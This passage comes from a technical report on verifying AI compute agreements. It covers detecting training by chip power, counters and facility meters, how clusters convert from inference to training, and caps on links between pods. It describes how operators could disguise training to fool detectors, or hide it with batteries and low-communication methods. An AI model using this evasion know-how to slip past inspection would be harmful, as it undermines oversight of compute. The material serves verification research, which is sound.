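| OpenAI, research to serving, March 2025 | Not published | Not published | None reported |
| *Aryl*, idle inference servers lent to training | Varied with user traffic | Not given | None reported |
| Reinforcement learning tests by Jacob and colleagues (described below) | 4 to 8 GPUs | 0.2 to 3.6% of running time | None |

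None of these cases involves an entire serving cluster switching to one huge training job, and the largest training jobs use far more chips than these cases did. Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. DeepSeek's whole serving fleet in early 2025 was about 2% of that size. The documented cases make it very plausible that a few thousand well-connected chips could be switched quickly through software alone. Switching 100,000 should involve the same steps, but operators would have to find far more faulty parts and the job would cross more network boundaries, so the switch may not be as fast.

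### Traffic on a shared network

A large job's traffic shows up on the network once it is running, but the figures can be hard to interpret. Konishi and colleagues recorded traffic at the busiest node in each of two jobs. In the 64-node job, each of the node's eight ports peaked at about 22.6 gigabytes per second, less than a quarter of its nominal capacity. In the 32-node job, six ports peaked at about 18.9 gigabytes per second and the other two at about 8. These figures are averages over roughly a minute, during which training alternates many times between calculating and communicating, so the true peaks were probably higher.

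Counters on the switches were harder to interpret because they add up the traffic of every job that uses the switch. During the 32-node job, a separate six-node job used some of the same switches and inflated the totals. To attribute traffic to one job, Konishi and colleagues needed counters on the nodes and the scheduler's record of which job was using each node, neither of which an outsider with access only to the switches would have.

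SAKURAONE's records show how much the work on a cluster can change while the equipment stays the same. Over the project, 76.9% of jobs ran on a single node but took 1.8% of the GPU time. Jobs on 17 or more nodes were 3.3% of the total and took 73.3% of the GPU time. An inspector who looked at a random busy GPU would therefore probably find it working on a large job, even though most jobs were small. The records cannot be used to compare training and inference traffic, because SAKURAONE did not serve users.

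### Inference that needs a fast network

For the largest models, fast links between nodes are now a poor sign that a cluster's owner plans to train, because inference can need them too. They may have been a reasonable sign when most models fitted on one node.

An inference system first processes the whole prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time. Processing the prompt depends mostly on how quickly the chips can do arithmetic, while generating the answer depends more on how quickly they can read their memory. Many operators therefore run the two phases on different groups of chips, and the first group sends its intermediate results to the second over the network.

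Large models also make the groups bigger. DeepSeek's models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek spread the experts over 32 GPUs for processing prompts and 144 GPUs for generating text. At every layer with experts, each token had to travel to the GPUs holding its experts and back. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that 400-gigabit InfiniBand, a type of network also common in training clusters, connected DeepSeek's nodes. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a similar system that served one DeepSeek model on 96 GPUs in 12 nodes, again with prompt processing and text generation separated.

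Longer prompts also give operators a reason to install faster interconnects for inference. Madhavan and colleagues cite data from coding agents in which the median initial prompt was about 96,000 tokens long. They also cite a case in which communication took more than 65% of the time needed to process a prompt on inference GPUs with limited bandwidth. In their simulations, prompts of a million tokens benefited from a single pod of 1,152 GPUs joined by optical links. An operator who built such a pod for inference would have much of the interconnect that training needs, though inference doesn't require one.

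Inference GPUs can also work in step, as they do in training. *Valve* (2026), which describes a system for sharing GPUs between urgent and less urgent inference, notes that inference jobs that split one model across several GPUs run in lockstep. The GPUs behind live services are often less coordinated. In the production records, 32% of instances had GPUs whose active periods only partly overlapped. Scale is the clearer difference, since an inference group may keep a few dozen or a few hundred chips in step, while a large training job keeps all its chips in step.

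### Training that contains inference

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish inference from training. In this kind of training, a model writes answers to a set of problems, software scores them, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes new answers. Writing the answers is inference, and the same programs that serve users can do it.

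Many systems run both inference and training on the same GPUs and switch between them at every step. In *TIDE*, Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how long this switching takes on machines with four to eight GPUs. In one set-up, eight GPUs each ran a copy of a model to write answers, then regrouped as four training copies of two GPUs each, because training needs more memory. Moving the programs' data in and out of GPU memory at these switches took 0.2 to 3.6% of total GPU time. For a five-minute step, that would be about 0.6 to 11 seconds.

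These are the shortest switching times in the engineering reports, but they come from an easy case. Both programs were already on the machine, one active and one suspended, and there were at most eight GPUs to coordinate. A cluster that had been serving users would also have to drain its traffic and load a training job from storage.

In the system that Jacob and colleagues propose, inference and training overlap. GPUs that finish generating answers early start training on the completed answers while others are still generating. The system can also move unfinished answers onto fewer GPUs, which frees the rest sooner. All the GPUs still wait for each other before updating the weights. The system ran up to 1.36 times as fast as the conventional arrangement. Anyone who sampled its GPUs at a given moment could find some doing inference and others training for the same job.

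Other systems use separate groups of chips for the two tasks. The group that generates answers would closely resemble an ordinary inference cluster, except that it regularly receives new weights and sends its output to a training program instead of users. A cluster could therefore start contributing to training without the kind of reconfiguration described above. A rule that allowed a cluster to do "inference only" would have to specify whether generating answers for training counts as inference.

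Clusters may also run a mix of separate jobs. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) models a shared pool of GPUs using records of 98,000 computing jobs at MIT and 44 million requests to Microsoft's AI services. In the model, inference has priority, and queued jobs such as training fill the remaining capacity. The operator can pause those jobs at a checkpoint when user demand returns. In a cluster like this, the share of chips used for training rises and falls all day. There may be no single moment an inspector could call the switch, so a declaration would have to limit the size or duration of training jobs instead.

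### Chips and sites that resist conversion

Some equipment is better suited to inference than to training. Madhavan and colleagues describe a move from general-purpose GPUs to chips designed for one phase of inference. Groq's processors, for example, are designed for fast, predictable memory access, which helps with generating text. Such chips may lack the memory or software for training. Chips designed to process prompts could be easier to convert, because processing prompts, like training, requires a lot of parallel arithmetic.

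A fleet with several kinds of chip is also awkward to combine into one job. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and can give each kind the work that suits it. In a synchronised run across all of them, the faster chips would be idle much of the time while the slower ones finished. In 2022, *Aryl*'s production system had only experimental support for training on mixed GPUs.

Distance is harder to fix than either. ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era* describes PPIO, a Chinese company that serves AI models from more than 3,900 computing nodes across the country. This works well for inference because each request can go to one site, and the company was processing over 130 billion tokens a day. But changing the scheduler would not turn those nodes into one conventional training cluster. The chips would have to exchange updates over long-distance links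 at every iteration, so PPIO would need much faster connections between sites or a training method that communicates far less often.

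## Experiments on telling training from inference

An outsider checking whether a cluster is training a model may have no access to its scheduler, or no reason to trust it. In 2026, several teams of researchers tested whether they could detect training from the chips' electrical behaviour. Their detectors recognised undisguised training in almost every test. But each test used either a computer simulation or at most eight chips, and none followed a real cluster as it switched between inference and training.

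### The physical signs of training

Training and inference both begin with a forward pass, in which the chip runs the model from input to output. Only training continues with a backward pass, which calculates the gradients, and then an update to the weights.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much as processing it in inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that anyone hiding a training job can move this energy use around but cannot avoid it. This is true of the energy per token, but a power sensor does not measure how many tokens a chip processes, and a chip that processed three times as many tokens in inference would use roughly as much energy as one in training.

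Researchers ran 286 non-training configurations, mostly inference, on one type of chip and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them, the ratio was within the range for training. One form of prompt processing matched training almost exactly. A detector therefore has to look at how the signals change over time as well as at their average level.

The weight update is the most recognisable event in the single-chip recordings reported in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). During an update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so it draws less current. This appears in the recordings as a brief, deep dip between the flatter stretches of the forward and backward passes.

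The power swings of a large training job also have a regular rhythm, because the synchronised chips draw more power while calculating than while exchanging gradients. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, give a rate of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second. They took this range from a model by Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, in which calculation fills 55 to 80% of each cycle. Ko and Zhu assume that power drops by about 30%, while *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second.

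A single chip barely shows this rhythm because it has no other chips to wait for. On one A100, Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured a swing of only a few watts out of about 370. Swings add up across synchronised chips but mostly cancel across unrelated ones. Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power drawn by 2 to 16 four-chip nodes while fine-tuning (further training) a language model. The typical size of the fluctuations grew linearly with the number of nodes. If the nodes were unrelated, it would grow only with the square root of that number, so going from 2 nodes to 16 would multiply it by 2.8 instead of 8.

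The rhythm can reach the electricity grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describe a year-long record from Dominion, a utility in Virginia, with a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or one every 2.5 seconds. Engineers first mistook it for a stability problem on the grid, then traced it to data-centre workloads. The record is good evidence that such cycles can pass through the equipment between the chips and the grid, but it was not a test of whether training can be distinguished from inference.

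### Counters on the chip and a probe on its cable

Nvidia's chips report measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these measurements once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, and 62% of the runs were training. Their detector was a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether each 30-second window of readings comes from training.

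The detector correctly classified 98.2% of windows from runs it had not seen before. It found 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. It did almost as well with five-second windows. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work was above 99%. But detectors trained on a single consumer GPU model often had accuracy below 50% on data-centre chips, so an inspectorate would need examples from a range of hardware to train its detector.

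Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector in response. On average, the detector recognised 92.2% of disguised work of kinds it had not been trained on. The hardest cases came from the last round, when the designers of the disguises could study the previous version of the detector. Its accuracy on these was 43 to 87%, depending on the disguise. Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, but this helps an inspector only if the examples are available before an operator uses the disguise.

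Gargiulo and Kulp put a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current through its magnetic field, ten million times a second, in five-second recordings. They recorded 17 language models doing inference and three forms of training, ten times each, which gave 680 recordings. Another 250 recordings covered 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their detector sorted the 930 recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, always on language models it had not been trained on. Guessing "training" every time would have been right 55% of the time. The very fast sampling was unnecessary, since accuracy was still about 95% when they kept only one sample in 256.

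They also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four kinds of disguise, and tested each kind on a detector trained on the other three. Detection was at least 99% for three of the kinds. For the fourth it was between 48 and 88%, a wide range because results varied among the 17 models. A rule for detecting the dip of a weight update raised this to at least 98%. The researchers chose a threshold for the rule that added no false alarms in the recordings they used to set it, but it added some in recordings they had held back. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%.

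The inference recordings contain only prompt processing, not text generation. This makes the test harder in one way, because prompt processing resembles training more closely than text generation does. But a chip that serves users may spend much of its time generating text, and the 97% figure does not cover that work.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published detectors on new recordings from the same type of chip. The one trained on disguised examples labelled every window of prompt processing as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows but completely missed one run in which training was hidden beside inference. Kimpson used a much smaller model and different recording settings, so these results do not overturn the original 97%, but they suggest that a detector's accuracy on one collection of workloads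 is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. A detector that mistakes prompt processing for training could flag every chip that an operator had set aside for prompt processing.

### A simulated meter for a whole facility

Putting a probe on every chip in a large cluster would take a lot of work, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a single meter on a facility's power supply could do instead. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated five-minute power records. One large training run dominated the facility in 200 of the records, and inference took its place in another 200. Both sets included the same mix of small training and fine-tuning jobs, which together used about 10% of the power. The detector therefore had to find one large run rather than just any training, which makes this test the closest to a cluster switching to a single training job.

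The rhythm of a real run wanders as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the detector has to follow it. It divides each record into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in each frame. It then searches for a path through the frames that stays on a strong frequency without jumping around. The score of a path is:

V = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ − s) / n

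- L₁ to Lₙ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how far the path's frequency stands above the typical level in each frame.
- s is the total number of steps, each of 0.0625 Hz, by which the path changes frequency.
- n is the number of frames, which is 36 for a five-minute record.

The detector keeps the score of the highest-scoring path. A training rhythm scores well because it stays strong while changing frequency slowly. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps around at random, so a path either loses points for the jumps or passes through weak frequencies. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.91 so that only 1% of records without a dominant training run exceeded it. One example inference record scored 0.73.

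When nothing was done to hide the training, the detector found every training run if the rhythm's frequency varied moderately and 96% if it varied most. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 23% once the frequency varied by 0.4 Hz. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, but at one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Rahman and Tajdari also read their counters once a second, so their detector probably relied on patterns slower than this rhythm.

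The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows. But large training runs last for weeks, so the researchers simulated 200 disguised runs of 24 hours each and combined the evidence from all the windows. They caught 44% of the runs within an hour and 87% within a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run.

The chance of detection depended heavily on the run's rhythm. At some rhythms the detector flagged only 1 to 7% of windows, compared with 1% when there was no large training run. This is why 26 runs went undetected for a day, when almost none would have if every window had carried an independent 27% chance of detection. Of those 26 runs, 25 would probably have gone undetected by this test however long they continued. With the disguise, a small test model needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. Nobody has checked whether the increase would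 be similar for a very large model.

The method detects a regular rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce. In a further test with related detectors, five loads that did not train a model, including inference requests sent at regular intervals, looked like training in at least 97% of records. Operators may also install batteries to protect the grid from power swings, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter would hide training by removing the rhythm. A second meter on the chips' side of the battery would still record it.

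The simulated inference is the weakest part of the study. The researchers based the simulated training on published measurements, but they devised the simulated inference themselves and did not compare it with real power records. Because false alarms depend on what inference looks like, the 1% false-alarm rate is the study's figure most likely to change at a real facility.

Power records are also a poor measure of how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the most hidden computation that a power record alone could fail to rule out. For A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the most the machine could have computed in the declared number format during the same period. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip calculates faster in some formats than in others. This is a cautious upper limit, but they also found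 a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times that amount. If inspectors could rerun the declared work and impose several other restrictions, the limit fell to 0.059. An agreement that allowed training up to a certain size could therefore not rely on a power meter alone.

### Checking a chip against its declared work

The detectors described so far relied on learned or assumed patterns of training. In his study testing the published detectors, Kimpson also built a monitor that needed no examples of training. He recorded the current of an H200 while it did permitted work (idling, processing prompts and generating text), and the monitor flagged anything that differed from those recordings.

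Kimpson's study is the only one of these that tests how quickly a sensor can detect the start of training. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes, between stretches of inference. The monitor detected all of them. For the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. In the other 47 cases, the alarm was already on when the episode began, usually soon after the previous episode had ended.

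The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. It raised no false alarms during that half hour of text generation, but such a short test can't rule out a true rate of up to six an hour.

An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, but not necessarily that it was training. Ordinary computing unrelated to AI kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but does not establish a violation.

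The approach depends on the original recordings. When Kimpson left some permitted work out of them, the monitor was in alarm during almost all of that work, and inspectors would soon have noticed. Another incomplete set of recordings was more dangerous because the monitor missed all 188 episodes but raised no alarms during permitted text generation or idling, so it appeared to be working well. Inspectors would need to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training work. They would also have to record each new kind of work, and a commercial operator may serve many models and replace them often. Kimpson used one small model and did not test how the effort would grow.

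### Whose word each sensor relies on

The studies differ in who controls the sensor as much as in what it measures. Control matters because even the most accurate sensor is useless if the operator can change its readings.

| Sensor | Who controls it | What an inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip (Rahman and Tajdari) | The operator's software reads and sends them | That the readings are genuine |
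| Probe on the power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | The inspector | That nobody has interfered with the probe |
| Probe with recordings of declared work (Kimpson) | The inspector owns the probe, but the operator runs the chip | That the recordings contain all the permitted work and nothing else |
| Facility meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | The inspector | That all the chips' power passes through the meter, without smoothing on the way |

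Chip counters can still be useful if the suspect is a cloud customer, because the cloud company controls the machines and can trust the counters. If the suspect owns the machines, the inspector would be relying on the suspect's own figures. Rahman and Tajdari say that their method would then need counters that nobody can alter, signed transmission of the readings, and a way to confirm that the monitoring software is genuine. In their paper on hidden computation, Kimpson and colleagues write that the necessary protections do not yet exist.

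An outside power meter can partly check the chip's own counters. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into an inexpensive meter and compared the meter's readings with the chip's. The readings were closely correlated for undisguised work. During some disguised runs, the meter also measured extra activity by the computer's main processor, which the chip's counters could not detect.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe doesn't rely on the operator's software, but inspectors would have to get inside the machines and probably stay on site to protect the equipment. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need 100,000 probes, unless inspectors monitored only a sample. A facility meter requires far less access, but it measures only the total for the whole facility, like an enrichment monitor on a pipe shared by ten cascades, so a job on a small share of the chips could go unnoticed.

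### What a 3% false-positive rate means

Suppose inspectors use Rahman and Tajdari's detector on 1,000 chips that are all doing inference. Each chip gives one reading every 30 seconds, so in five minutes the inspectors collect 10,000 readings. If the detector wrongly flags 3.06% of them, as in the published test, it will raise about 306 false alarms every five minutes.

Now suppose that a few training readings are added to these 10,000. The share of alarms that are real is:

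real share = 0.989 T / (0.989 T + 0.0306 N)

Here T is the number of training readings and N is the number of inference readings. The factor 0.989 is the share of training that the detector finds.

| Training readings added to 10,000 inference readings | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 306 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 306 | 76% |
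| 10,000 | 9,890 | 306 | 97% |

The share of the detector's alarms that are real therefore depends on how common training is, and can range from almost all to almost none. In the published test, 97.4% of alarms were real, partly because most of the test runs were training. The share would be much lower at a facility that mostly ran inference.

Inspectors could wait for three alarms in a row from the same chip. If errors were independent, this would cut the false-positive rate from 3.06% to about 0.003% (0.0306³). But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that mistakes one window of prompt processing for training will probably mistake the next one too, as happened in every window of Kimpson's test.

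An inspector can detect one large training job much more easily. In a single round of readings from 1,000 inference chips, the detector would flag about 31 by mistake. If the operator switched 500 of them to training, it would flag about 510. Independent errors could not plausibly cause such a jump. A new AI model introduced on hundreds of chips at once might, though, if the detector mistook its inference for training. The inspectors would know that something had changed across the cluster, but would still have to find out what.

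### Untested parts of the problem

None of these experiments tested whether a sensor could detect a change to a cluster's network or scheduler. The sensors respond to what the chips are doing, so they might reveal a training job without showing how the operator had connected the chips for it. If an operator had installed new cables for training but had not yet started the job, the readings would be ordinary.

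There is also little evidence about detecting the moment when a cluster switches to training. Rahman and Tajdari classified separate windows or recordings, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. In the facility simulation, the large training run was either present for the whole five minutes or absent. Kimpson timed the start of training, but only on one chip. In Vercellino and colleagues' measurements, about three minutes of loading and preparation came before the regular swings of fine-tuning. A facility meter that relied on those swings would miss this stage, although a few minutes would matter little for a job that lasted weeks.

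In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) describe a method that raises an alarm when the power demand at several substations begins to rise and fall together, which could happen if one training job were spread over several sites. They tested it on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, using data centres working independently as the comparison. They did not compare against data centres serving users, so the method might also respond to inference that rose and fell together.

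None of the four detection studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads either, so they do not show how a detector would classify chips that generate answers for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to separate as their methods converge.

The largest gap is scale. No detector in these studies has been tried on measurements from more than eight chips at once, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham lacked the equipment for the multi-chip measurements they were planning. The best test would be to meter a fleet like DeepSeek's from outside, because its nightly switch would provide a new example each day. Large operators rarely release such data because they consider their facilities' power use commercially sensitive.

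## Proposals for checking a cluster's connections

Power sensors and chip counters can detect a training job only after it has started. Inspectors could instead check whether a cluster's connections allow a large training job. If the links between groups of chips are too slow, the operator cannot run one efficiently, however the jobs are scheduled. Researchers have proposed limiting the speed of these links, and also installing devices that would record the traffic between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the operator's account of the work.

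These proposals are still design studies, and no agreement is known to have used them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists laws, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, that require developers to test or report on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. As Rahman describes them, none of these laws restricts how operators connect their chips.

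### Slow links around each pod

Large training runs in a single data centre normally depend on fast links in a fixed, known layout, according to *Agora* (2026). Engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links, which are inside a node, and the rest on the slower network between nodes. The traffic between nodes is still heavy, because the copies of the model have to combine their gradients at every step.

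*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the network traffic between groups of chips. Chips would sit in pods of about 128, with ordinary fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link could carry users' text but would be too slow for the gradients exchanged when training one model across pods. This is meant to make a large training run take about 100 times as long, so a three-month run would take 25 years.

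Their worked example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights. Meta mostly trained it on groups of 128 chips, each with its own copy of the model. The gradient has one number per weight, and at two bytes per number it comes to:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 GB

Each group has to send and receive this much at every step. A step took about 6.2 seconds, so a pod needs about 131 GB per second in each direction to keep up. A single link of 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 50 GB per second, would take about 16 seconds. If each of the 128 chips had its own 400 Gb/s link and the chips shared the load equally, the exchange would take about 0.13 seconds.

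Text needs far less bandwidth than gradients. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any token. Meta reported that 16 chips could process about 5,000 prompt tokens per second. A pod of 128 would process 40,000 if speed rose in proportion. Sending those tokens would take 85 KB per second, about 1.5 million times less than the gradients. Generating text is slower and needs only about 17 KB per second.

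Scher and Thiergart suggest an example cap of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), or 125 KB per second, in each direction. The table gives transfer times over a single link.

| Data crossing the edge of a pod, one way | Size | At 400 Gb/s | At 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient for one training step | 810 GB | 16 seconds | 75 days |
| Gradient compressed 100 times | 8.1 GB | 0.16 seconds | 18 hours |
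| One second of prompts for the whole pod | 85 KB | About 2 millionths of a second | 0.68 seconds |
| One second of generated text | 17 KB | Under a millionth of a second | 0.14 seconds |

A much looser cap would be enough to stop ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart chose such a low one because developers can train with less communication. They assume that pods might exchange gradients once every 100 steps, and compress them 100 times, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 10,000. If pods calculate and communicate at the same time, the slower activity sets the pace, and the slowdown is:

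slowdown = D / (B × T)

- D is the data each pod sends per exchange, here 8.1 GB.
- B is the cap, 125 KB per second.
- T is the calculating time between exchanges, 620 seconds.

This gives a slowdown of about 105, close to the target.

An operator could also give each pod different layers of one very deep model, so that pods pass on intermediate results instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the cap would then let through 12.5 tokens per second, if each token required sending 5,000 16-bit numbers. Even with 100-fold compression, training would process 1,250 tokens per second, about 1/2,000 of the rate in Meta's run.

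### How inspectors would verify the cap

The link out of each pod would run through special network equipment with a physical switch. One switch position would limit the link to about 1 Mb/s, and the other would allow normal high speed. Inspectors would check the switches on random visits, and cameras would watch them between visits. Someone would also have to monitor the supply of this equipment, because a cable that appears to be slow could have been tampered with to carry data at high speed.

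Hidden links are harder to rule out. A radio link of about 500 Mb/s, as fast as a 5G phone, could be enough for pods to train together. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They expect the whole arrangement to be feasible in less than two years, with only small changes to existing technology.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle to checking connections than to most other checks, because inspectors need to see cables and switches but not the operator's code, weights or data, although the operator still has to let foreign inspectors into the building.

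The cap would make it impractical to load a new model, since Llama's weights would take 75 days to arrive. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting operators switch to high speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, and leave the details open. An operator with an hour of high speed every 48 hours could train normally for that hour, so training would be only 48 times slower. To keep training at least 100 times slower, each high-speed period would have to be shorter than about 29 minutes. Loading the model takes 16 seconds over one 400 Gb/s link, so a minute or two should be enough, and a camera could time the period.

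Network equipment is easy to replace, so a government could relax the cap if large training runs became safe, but it could also break the agreement quickly. Scher and Thiergart mention the US withdrawal from the JCPOA as an example of the kind of political change that might lead to such a break.

A more permanent version would lock chips into fixed sets during manufacture, so that each chip could communicate quickly only with others in its set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible basis for such a limit, encrypted links between chips. These could let an outsider verify which chips are connected and could limit how many an operator joins together. A fixed set would need fewer visits than a slow cable, but it would not cover chips already in use unless somebody modified them. The paper also lists unsolved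 problems: a state could attack the chips physically, the mechanism could leak private information, and it would have to work with many chip designs and network layouts.

### Legitimate work that needs faster links

A cap designed for text would slow services that produce pictures, sound or video. A one-megabyte picture would take eight seconds to leave the pod at 1 Mb/s, and the pod could send nothing else during that time. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to solve this. They suggest keeping many pods for text only and placing extra oversight on those that handle other media. Another option is a higher cap for incoming data than for outgoing data, which would let a model receive pictures but send out only text.

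Large text models can also exceed the example pod's limits. DeepSeek generates text on groups of 144 GPUs, which would be too big for the pod, and their traffic with the groups that process prompts would exceed the cap. Scher and Thiergart expect regulators to adjust pod sizes to the work, but a larger pod can also do more training by itself. DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train. At the same speed per chip, a 128-chip pod would need about two and a half years to do that much training. A pod of 1,152 chips, the size that Madhavan and colleagues simulated for very long prompts, would need about 100 days. Newer chips would shorten both times.

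The cap also doesn't stop a pod from generating text that somebody later uses for training. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if most of the computation for training shifted to producing such data, the cap might barely slow training. Reinforcement learning partly works this way. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run that trained a model with 32 billion weights, the machines generating answers used four times as much computation as those updating the weights, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The cap would still slow this kind of training, because the machines generating answers need updated weights. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-weight model is 64 GB, which would take about six days to transfer at 1 Mb/s. A model that generated training data without needing updates would avoid this delay.

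### Training that needs little communication

The most serious technical objection is that developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then shares only the total change in its weights. Other methods compress what the groups share, for example by sending only the largest changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that such methods could serve large companies with several clusters in different places, as well as volunteers on the internet. An operator with many capped pods would be in a similar position to those companies.

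*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what was then the largest training run of this kind over the internet. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with no more than 20 contributing at once. Each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. They trained separately for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were calculating 94.5% of the time. The links ran at no more than 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads.

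The resulting model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. The comparison is loose because the training data differed and Llama 2 was already an old model. Still, the result is good evidence that capping connections at ordinary internet speeds would not prevent joint training.

The example cap is 110 times lower than the upload speed in that run. Lidin and colleagues exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146. That factor assumes four-byte numbers, so it falls to about 73 for the two-byte numbers in the Llama example. Together, the two methods reduce the data sent by a factor of about 2,200 (30 × 73). Scher and Thiergart had allowed for a factor of 10,000. With Covenant's methods, the Llama run would therefore still take about 480 times as long under the cap.

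The remaining margin is fairly small. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run with 10 billion weights, exchanged one-byte numbers every 100 steps, a roughly 200-fold saving on the same scale. Developers improved the saving elevenfold between the two runs, and less than another fivefold improvement would use up the allowance. Researchers have also trained a small model with exchanges only every 500 steps. If exchanges that infrequent worked with Covenant's compression, the slowdown would fall to about 29 times. They may not work for large models, since a follow-up model with 1.1 billion weights already did worse with exchanges every 500 steps than every 125.

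Smaller pods need a lower cap. Each Covenant participant, with eight chips, uploaded about 2 GB per exchange. At 1 Mb/s, that would take 4.4 hours, or 13 times as long as the computation. This ratio is well below the target of 100 because eight chips compute much more slowly than 128. Eight chips also handle much less text, so regulators could lower their cap by a factor of about 16, which would restore a slowdown of about 200.

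Scher and Thiergart reply that gradients take up so much more data than text that better training methods probably won't close the gap, though regulators would have to revise the cap over time. They add that text compresses well, probably to less than one bit per token instead of 17. This is a strong reply even if training comes to need much less data transfer, because regulators could lower the cap to about a seventeenth of its level without slowing text services.

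Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet-based training runs up to late 2025 used about a thousandth as much computation as frontier models. Their computation was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the frontier, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade. This is only slightly reassuring for a cap on declared data centres, because Epoch AI's doubt is about whether volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips, and the owner of a large data centre already has them. Epoch AI considers internet-based training at frontier scale technically feasible.

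Training in separate groups lowers the quality of the model. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If the loss continued at that rate, 128 pods would need about 2.6 times as much computation as a normal cluster to reach the same quality, in addition to any delay from the cap. A government determined to break an agreement might accept the extra computation and delay.

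Distributed training is also a problem for rules that depend on finding large clusters. Rahman favours chip tracking, whistleblowers and inspections over limits on internet speed, but is discussing hidden sites, where nobody can check the cables. Scher and Thiergart's cap is for buildings that inspectors can enter.

### Network taps, work records and re-running

Other proposals call for checking what the operator uses the links for, without limiting their speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys such methods, drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews. It discusses rules on work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

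One method uses network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. The operator declares what each part of the cluster is doing, and a computer that both sides trust checks whether the traffic matches. A tap could reveal a change from inference to training quite directly, because chips that had been serving users separately would start exchanging gradients. It would record the contents of the traffic as well as the total amount, which is all that the counters on a network switch can give.

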